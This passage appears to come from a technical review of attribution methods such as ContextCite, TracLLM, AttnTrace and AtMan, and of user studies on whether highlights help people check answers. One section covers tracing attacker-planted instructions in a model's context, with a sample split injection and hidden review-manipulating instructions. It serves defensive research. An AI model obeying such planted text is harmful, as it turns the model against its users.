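map of a word = (1/H) Σₕ resize( (1/T) Σₜ Mₜₕ )

where Mₜₕ is the word's map in head h at step t. Suppose one head gives "dog" a weight of 0.6 and "grass" 0.1 at some position, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The averages are 0.4 and 0.3, so DAAM links that position to the dog.

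The DAAM paper validates its maps by checking whether the maps of nouns outline the right objects and by having people rate maps for all kinds of words. Both checks measure plausibility. The paper then uses DAAM to study common errors and finds that adjectives affect too much of the picture and that naming two things of the same kind makes the result worse.

DAAM inherits the problems of attention weights. For example, a background that no word describes must still attend to something in the prompt. A test of faithfulness would remove or replace a word, generate the picture again from the same noise, and check whether the highlighted region changes most. According to *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026), the editing method Prompt-to-Prompt modifies these maps to keep a picture's layout while changing its prompt. This is evidence that cross-attention influences where things appear,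 but not that DAAM's average gives each word the right share.

Later work mostly refines the averaging. *Selective Aggregation* favours heads that respond to the relevant visual concept. In the example, using only the first head would give "dog" 0.6 and "grass" 0.1, a much clearer result. *Attention Dynamics* keeps the steps separate, so a user can see when two words compete for the same region. It uses DAAM as its baseline and warns that attention maps do not reliably outline objects.

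Some newer generators are transformers throughout, and they also produce unusually long vectors. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tried to identify what a picture shows from single register tokens. Accuracy was about 90% for some registers but only about 2% for those with the longest vectors. In DINOv2, by contrast, the long vectors held the most information about the whole picture, so length alone doesn't show whether a vector summarizes the picture or is an empty sink.

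## Do attributions help people check a model's answers?

A high score on a sentence or an image patch shows a reader where to look, but the reader still has to decide whether the answer is right. Most of the evidence that these scores are useful comes from experiments in which a program, rather than a person, checked the answers.

### A model checks its own answers

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could help Llama 3 8B to judge its own answers. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer combines facts from several short documents, and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Each question went through four steps:

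1. Llama answers from the full context in a word or short phrase.
2. ContextCite scores the sentences using 256 ablations, and the software keeps the top k. For HotpotQA, it keeps the whole document around each of these sentences.
3. Llama merges the question and its answer into one statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris."
4. Llama reads only the text that was kept and answers yes or no to whether the statement follows. The probability of "yes" is the verification score.

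The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher verification score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUC was 5.0% higher on HotpotQA when Llama read only the top source than when it reread the full context, and 4.8% higher on Natural Questions when it read the top eight. But the best AUCs were no higher than about 0.66 and 0.74, so a wrong answer would score higher than a correct one at least a quarter of the time.

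In a second experiment, Llama answered each question again using only the top sources. Its F1 score rose by up to 3.1% on HotpotQA and 1.3% on Natural Questions, but keeping only one source on HotpotQA lowered it by 1.3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes finds the right sentence but misinterprets it because of irrelevant text. Removing that text can help in such cases, but not when the model relied on the wrong sentence.

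Both experiments compared ContextCite only with the full context, so they don't show that it beats an ordinary search for relevant sentences, which needs far less compute. The benefit may also vary between models and methods. In tests by Trinh and colleagues on the newer Qwen3-32B, ContextCite's top three passages did considerably worse than TracLLM's at preserving correct answers.

### Tracing planted instructions

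The third use of ContextCite is finding text that an attacker has planted in the context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. On Llama 3 8B, it did so in 90 of 91 successful attacks. The rates on Phi-3-mini were lower, at 90% for 20 handwritten attacks and 85% for 22 attacks that a program had optimised.

One of the misses may be a correct attribution. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model also refused when the planted text was absent, so the protester sentence probably caused the refusal.

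Planted text is harder to find in longer documents with repeated attacks. *TracLLM* planted the same false instruction five times in documents of about 11,000 words, which it divided into 100-word passages. In a second test, it planted five false passages per question in a large database, from which a search program retrieved 50 texts for the model. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset from each test. Precision is the share of returned passages that were planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned.

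| Method | Repeated instruction: precision | Repeated instruction: recall | Time | False passages: precision | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 s | 0.24 | 33 s |
| Asking the model to cite | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 s | 0.74 | 1 s |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 s | 0.82 | 152 s |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 s | 0.83 | 180 s |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 s | 0.87 | 2 s |
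| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 s | 0.89 | 144 s |

Leave-one-out fails because removing one copy of the instruction leaves four others. The method in the fifth row gives the model each passage alone as context and records the probability of the bad answer. Each planted passage is enough by itself to produce that answer, so the method matches TracLLM on the repeated instruction, and it takes about a hundredth of the time. It should do worse when an attacker splits the attack across passages, for example by stating in one that Bob's favourite phrase is "Pwned!" and asking for Bob's favourite phrase in another.

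TracLLM is designed to handle such cases. It scores passages in groups, discards the low-scoring groups, splits each remaining group in half, and repeats until single passages remain. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of passages.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) returned to attention weights. The method averages only the highest weights within each passage, because few tokens in a passage carry a useful signal. It repeats this on random subsets of the passages, so that planted copies less often draw attention weight away from each other. On HotpotQA, AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM, and took about 10 seconds instead of more than 100. AttnTrace's developers, who also developed TracLLM, made this comparison.

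If the attacked model is closed, Wang and colleagues assume that the investigator will use an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B instead. This may well identify an instruction that would influence both models, but the scores describe the open model, not the one that produced the bad output.

Tracing normally starts after someone notices a bad output, so it explains an attack rather than detecting it. AttnTrace can also help with detection by selecting the most influential passages of a long context for a separate detector to examine. In one demonstration, it found instructions hidden in a research paper to manipulate reviews written by a language model.

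### AtMan as a hallucination detector

The Decoder reported in *German AI startup cracks chatbot black box* that Aleph Alpha had made AtMan available in its Luminous language models, and that Luminous could by then withhold output that had no trusted sources. The company later included AtMan in PhariaAI, its platform for businesses and public bodies. Its documentation still described the feature in January 2026, but in July 2026 the Aleph Alpha documentation home page advertised explainability without mentioning AtMan, so it is unclear whether customers can still use it.

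Aleph Alpha suggests using attribution scores to detect hallucinations. In one of its examples, the model answers from general knowledge instead of the context. The scores show almost no influence from the context, so Aleph Alpha concludes that the answer is a hallucination. It concludes that an answer in another example is not a hallucination because the context has a strong positive influence.

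How strongly an answer depends on the context doesn't show whether it is true. A model can correctly name the capital of France from memory, without using the context. Llama's false statement about January temperatures in Antarctica depended heavily on the sentence about McMurdo Station, so it would count as reliable under Aleph Alpha's rule.

An attribution can still help a reader find an error like this one. The score points to the McMurdo sentence, and the reader can see the mistake by comparing that sentence with the claim.

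A sentence that supports the model's claim may itself be false. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because its context included a joke from Reddit. *TracLLM* can trace the advice to that comment, which does support it. To reject the answer, the reader needs to know that glue doesn't belong in food or that Reddit comments can be jokes. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) notes that a real citation can also support a false claim if its source is unreliable.

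A weaker version of Aleph Alpha's idea has some support. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) examined whether models answer from the prompt or from memory. It found that relying on the wrong source raised the risk of error by 30–70%, though relying on the right source didn't guarantee a correct answer. Low attribution scores for a document can therefore be a reason to check an answer that should have come from it.

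Citations that a model writes itself are no safer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) found that whether Llama 3.1 8B cites a document depends largely on whether names in the document match names in the question. According to the paper, such citations can make an answer look verifiable when it isn't grounded in the source.

### When people do the checking

Highlighting can make people faster and less careful. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to mark the key facts in a question and the matching facts in their answers. They then asked 63 students to each judge ten answers to maths and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

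| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 s | 62 s |
| Correct answers judged correctly | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 55% | 72% |

Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights would do so only if the model answered more than about 75% of questions correctly. Even then, highlights would make people miss more of the model's errors, which matters most to people whose job is to find them.

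The models selected these highlights themselves, so they aren't attribution scores. More faithful highlights might work better, but they could also mislead in the same way. A sentence the model misread will usually look relevant to the wrong answer, and a hurried reader may not check further.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared three aids for checking answers, using 162 people in three equal groups. Each person judged 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer, and the third read another model's explanation of why the answer was correct. The final column is calculated from the other results, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

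| Aid | Time per answer | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

Overall accuracy did not differ between the groups by a statistically significant amount, even though explanations had a large effect on which answers people accepted. People who read explanations accepted nearly all the correct answers, which made up for most of the errors they missed. They trusted the AI system more, but they didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other groups rated their own aids.

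These results favour showing people relevant text without a verdict, which an attribution can also do. But Irons and colleagues selected the paragraphs by word matching, so the study doesn't show that attribution scores would have selected better ones. Excerpts may also leave out something important. For answers that were lists or summaries, accuracy was somewhat lower with paragraphs than with the full article, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

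Other studies also support showing evidence. In a fact-verification experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that evidence alone raised people's accuracy from 61.5% to 79.3% when the AI system's judgement was right, and didn't lower it when that judgement was wrong. No other form of assistance tested did both.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a fact-checking study in which 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim. Explanations didn't increase over-reliance, perhaps because people could check them against the evidence. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who read explanations couldn't open the article.

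People can check a model's sources and still repeat its mistakes. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) recorded 30 instances in which people checked ChatGPT's sources, and in four of them the person gave the same wrong answer as ChatGPT.

Highlighting may also have no effect. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) gave tutors and online workers AI suggestions about tutoring decisions, some of them wrong. Tutors followed the AI's wrong suggestions 66% of the time when they saw only the suggestion and 65% when they also saw highlighted text. For online workers, the rates were 76% and 79%. Highlighting had no significant effect on over-reliance, but showing written reasoning increased it.

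Studies that show people attribution scores have mostly collected opinions. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), eighteen computer science students tried a tool called ELIA and gave its attribution heat map the study's lowest median rating, 3 out of 5 for ease of use. Participants in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) rated attributions for programming tasks as useful and faithful, but Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an attribution. *CafGa* (2025) asked experts which of three attributions best informed them about a model's reasoning and correctness, but this measures preference rather than the ability to spot errors.

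Researchers have also used a language model in place of a person to test whether attributions help predict a model's behaviour. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model had to predict another model's answers to altered questions. Of the attributions tested, those showing the most influential sentences helped it most, while single words gave too little context. However, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), a language model can make such predictions without using the explanation, so these results may not apply to people.

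A more direct test would show people answers with the input highlighted according to ContextCite or AtMan scores, and count how many errors they catch. It would also need one group with no highlights and another with random ones, because any highlighting might make people read faster or trust the answer more.

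## What can an input attribution not reveal?

Even a faithful attribution, read correctly, may not reveal what the model would do with a slightly different prompt, which is often what users care about most.

### Predicting the response to a changed input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves that any method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or SHAP, can fail at this. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is the sum of several functions, the scores for the model are the sums of the scores for those functions.

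An attribution score that satisfies completeness doesn't show whether increasing an input further would raise or lower the output. For example, two models with a single input x might both output 0 at the baseline of x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The first model's output rises steadily between these points, while the second's rises to 2 at x = 1 and then falls back to 1. Completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. But if x increases to 2.5 and both outputs continue in a straight line, the first rises to 1.25 and the second falls to 0.5.

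The theorem extends this to many inputs under two assumptions. The models must be flexible enough to bend like the second one, as neural networks easily are, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Models with the same scores can then behave in opposite ways near the input. In the worst case, any rule for inferring behaviour from scores, such as "a positive score means that raising the input raises the output", has rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers that add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

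The theorem shows that integrated gradients can be uninformative even though it satisfies completeness and linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

The theorem doesn't cover leave-one-out or AtMan, whose scores don't have to add up to the change in output, as the example of sources A and B showed. Each score correctly measures the effect of one specific change. But the effect of deleting "1922" from a passage doesn't show what the model would answer if "1922" were replaced with "1924".

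The best reply is that we may learn little about the models people use from a worst case over all possible models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of models that could have produced both the prediction and the explanation. By this definition, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the model's slopes and curvature are small enough.

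For example, suppose a function has a slope of 3 at some input. If the slope can change by at most 1 per unit, increasing the input by 0.5 raises the output by between 1.375 and 1.625. If the slope can change without limit, the output could change by any amount. Günther and colleagues also show that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees but not for decision trees in general. Their results are for tabular data, not text, and we can't assume that a large language model meets such conditions. The researchers suggest that developers could disclose how stable a model is, or vouch that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input.

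Some evidence also suggests that attributions help in practice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini predicted how three open models would answer a second question about the same passage. Its predictions were exactly correct 10 to 17 percentage points more often when it saw the sentence that scored highest for the model's first answer. The gain was only about 2 points when another model rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent explanation, so the sentence's original wording may have helped as much as knowing that the model relied on it.

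Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define what they want to know and query the model directly. They found that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. Someone who wants to know whether a loan assistant would treat an older applicant differently can change the age in the prompt and run the model again. Attribution can still help users decide what to change, since a long prompt allows more changes than anyone could try.

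### The same scores from different rules

Leave-one-out can give identical scores to two models that reach the same answer in different ways. For example, two models might both complete "The capital of the state that contains Chicago is" with "Springfield". The first works out that Chicago is in Illinois and then recalls the capital of Illinois. The second has memorised that "Springfield" goes with "capital" and "Chicago". Only the first could answer for a city it had never seen paired with a capital. Yet deleting "Chicago" lowers the probability of "Springfield" from 0.9 to 0.1 in both models, and deleting any other word also affects both equally.

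A better scoring formula would not necessarily help. If a method satisfies implementation invariance, its scores don't depend on how a network computes its outputs. Relevance propagation violates this axiom, so its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. But the difference may reflect only the order of multiplication, as in You and colleagues' example of 2 × 3 × 4, rather than a rule that a person could use.

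The same ambiguity arises in medicine. *Signal or noise?* examined heat maps for networks that classify electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A highlighted T-wave, one of the bumps in each heartbeat, could mean that the network used the wave's height, its shape or its distance from an earlier part of the beat, each of which has a different medical meaning.

A high score also doesn't show that an input is evidence for the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that many popular methods give scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose one sensor measures a signal plus interference, and a second measures only the interference. A model that subtracts the second reading from the first recovers the signal. With readings of 7 and 2, the output is 5, and input-times-gradient gives the sensors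 scores of 7 and −2. The second reading alone carries no information about the signal, but the model uses it, so the score is faithful. However, the score doesn't explain that the model uses the reading to cancel interference.

Scoring pairs of tokens gives a little more information. In a fact-checking example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the claim and the evidence both contain the name "Rodney". Unlike separate scores, a pair score can show that the model linked the two mentions, but it doesn't show what the model did with the link.

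Researchers who want to know what a model computed have to look inside it. *WASD* (2026) describes Circuit Tracer, a method from the AI company Anthropic that builds graphs of internal features. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the approach to image generators and sets out the main steps:

1. Researchers train a transcoder for each feed-forward block. This is a network that imitates the block using many features, of which only a few are active at a time.
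2. For one prompt, they replace the blocks with transcoders and add the transcoders' errors back as fixed amounts. They also fix the attention weights and the numbers that normalisation layers divide by. The model's output stays the same.
3. The remaining interactions between features are linear, so researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to later ones.
4. They keep the most influential features and connections.

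*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) writes the strength of a connection from feature s to feature t as

A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the activity of the first feature and w(s → t) is its linear effect on the second. If an "Illinois" feature has an activity of 4 and an effect of 0.5 on the logit of "Springfield", the connection has a strength of 2. In the first imaginary model, the graph should lead from "Chicago" through "Illinois" to "Springfield". In the second, "Illinois" should be missing. Researchers could check this by replacing the "Illinois" feature with one for Texas. The first model should then answer "Austin", while the second should not change its answer.

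Because these graphs hold the attention weights fixed, they don't show why a head attended to "Chicago" and not to another word. As in CP-LRP, a word that mattered only by directing attention gets no credit. It can also be hard to tell which heads carry a connection. In one case from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), it took more than forty heads to account for 80% of the attention effect in ordinary GPT-2, compared with five after further training had made its attention sparse. The graphs also don't explain the computations that the features fail to capture, which they represent as fixed errors.

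People also have to interpret the features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features to reduce this work, and *ADAG* (2026) generates descriptions automatically, with results for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that computing a graph for a simple question about a picture took 20 minutes on one H100 processor, using one of Google's Gemma-3 models. Each graph describes only one prompt, so showing that a model generally looks up the state first would require many graphs.

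### Knowledge stored in the weights

An attribution map scores only the parts of the prompt, so it can't show what the model learned in training. With the prompt "The capital of France is", the word "France" may get a high score for the answer "Paris" because it cues the model to recall a fact stored in its weights. If the prompt included an encyclopaedia article, a high score might instead mark the sentence from which the model copied the answer, and the score alone wouldn't show whether the model had recalled the answer or copied it.

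The total that a complete method divides among the sources can be small. Suppose a model outputs 1889 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, with a probability of 0.92 when the prompt includes an article about the tower and 0.90 when it doesn't. If the baseline is the prompt without the article and the method explains the log-probability, the article's scores will sum to only log(0.92/0.90), or about 0.02. If the software rescales the map so that the highest score is 1, one sentence will still be strongly highlighted.

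Low scores throughout the article can have several causes. The model may have answered from memory, the article may state the date twice, or the evidence may be spread over many weak hints. The attribution method may also have missed the right sentence. Running the model once more without the article helps narrow down the cause. A sharp fall in the answer's probability would mean that the article mattered even though the individual scores didn't show it. In this example the probability barely changes, so the model didn't need the article.

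A model may have used a date in an article even if it had also memorized that date. One way to investigate is to change the article's date from 1889 to 1899. If the model now answers 1899, it can take the date from the article even when that contradicts what it memorized. If it still answers 1889, it relies on memory when the two conflict. Neither result proves which source the model used when they agreed, since the conflict itself may change how it processes the article.

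Relevance propagation can have the opposite problem. You et al. argue that when all attention scores are equal, it spreads relevance evenly over the tokens, even if removing any one of them would barely change the output. So moderate scores on every token don't show that the answer came from the prompt.

Under the contributive definition, an article the model didn't need should get low scores. Training-data attribution tries to find where the stored knowledge came from by looking for influential documents in the training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared twelve such methods and found that methods of the same type largely agree, but methods of different types are not reliable substitutes for each other. Methods based on shared wording picked up superficial features of the prompts, while methods based on internal representations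 seemed to pick up patterns of behaviour.

### When methods disagree

Input attribution methods can disagree about the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of participants said they had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The study covered six methods and four tasks, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

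More recent results also show only partial agreement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the scores that integrated gradients, a second gradient method and SHAP assigned to 116 internal features used to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The rank correlations between methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The two gradient methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP. The agreement between the gradient methods is weak evidence that either is right, because they are similar and may share a flaw.

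Attribution methods can disagree because they often measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to five choices: what it means for an input to be absent, which baseline to compare the input with, which path to follow from that baseline, which altered inputs to try, and what quantity to pass back through the network.

The first choice alone can change which inputs get credit. Suppose two inputs are always equal, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a model outputs the first. We want to explain the output when both are 1. If we fill in a missing input without regard to the other, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0, because the model ignores the second input. If we infer the missing input from the one we know, each gets 0.25, because knowing either input is enough to predict the output. Both calculations are correct, but the first calculation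 is clearly better for contributive attribution, since changing only the second input would never affect the output.

This reply explains disagreements between methods, but a single method's scores can also be unstable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made small random changes to the attention parameters of DistilBERT and ranked tokens by the average attention they received. Of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, 88% changed order in more than a tenth of the comparisons. The figure was only 14.5% for models that differed through fine-tuning, which changed the parameters much less, so the 88% figure probably overstates the instability users would see in practice.

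*Signal or noise?* reports an average correlation of 0.52 between heat maps from networks that differed only in their random starting values. The paper treats this as a problem because of implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function should get the same attributions. But networks that are about equally accurate may have learned different rules, so the axiom doesn't apply to them. The variation makes the maps unsuitable for discovering general facts about heart disease, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about each network.

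Günther and colleagues also note that a malicious provider can manipulate many kinds of explanation to mislead the people who receive them.

### Does a model's written account match its attributions?

A user could ask the model why it gave an answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same words in a prompt influence both the answer and the explanation. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations for each answer. They then computed attribution scores for each answer and explanation, and measured the rank correlation between the answer's scores and those of each of its explanations.

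Across four datasets, the average correlation was between 0.11 and 0.22 with LIME, and between 0.39 and 0.46 with integrated gradients. The averages were about the same for correct and incorrect answers. On one question, the 3B model chose "windy", influenced mainly by "sails" and "windy". The best-matching explanation, with a correlation of 0.25, said that wind fills the sails. The worst match, at 0.08, focused on calm seas.

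These low correlations suggest that explanations often draw on different parts of the prompt than the answers they are meant to explain. But the correlations don't directly measure whether an explanation is true. The scores show which words influenced the explanation, not which words it names as reasons. An explanation also has to form complete sentences and follow instructions, so even an honest one might have a correlation well below 1.

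The choice of attribution method affects how individual explanations rank, as well as the averages. On about 10,880 questions, Admoni and colleagues checked whether LIME and integrated gradients agreed on which of the five explanations matched the answer best. The two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures. Training the models to write explanations that scored better with one method also did little to improve their scores with the other.

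A model's explanations can also contradict each other. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) prompted models to decide whether two records describe the same thing, name the parts that mattered, and propose changes that would reverse the decision. If a model lists brand and price as most important but proposes changing brand and title, only half of its changes involve the parts it listed. Agreement was low for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama 3.1, but higher for Claude 4.6. Even full agreement would only show that a model's explanations are consistent with each other, not that they describe its computation.

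Reasoning written before the answer may be more useful than a justification written afterwards. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, justifications improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of a model's answer to a second question by only 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning improved them by 18 to 24. However, Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage rather than about Llama.
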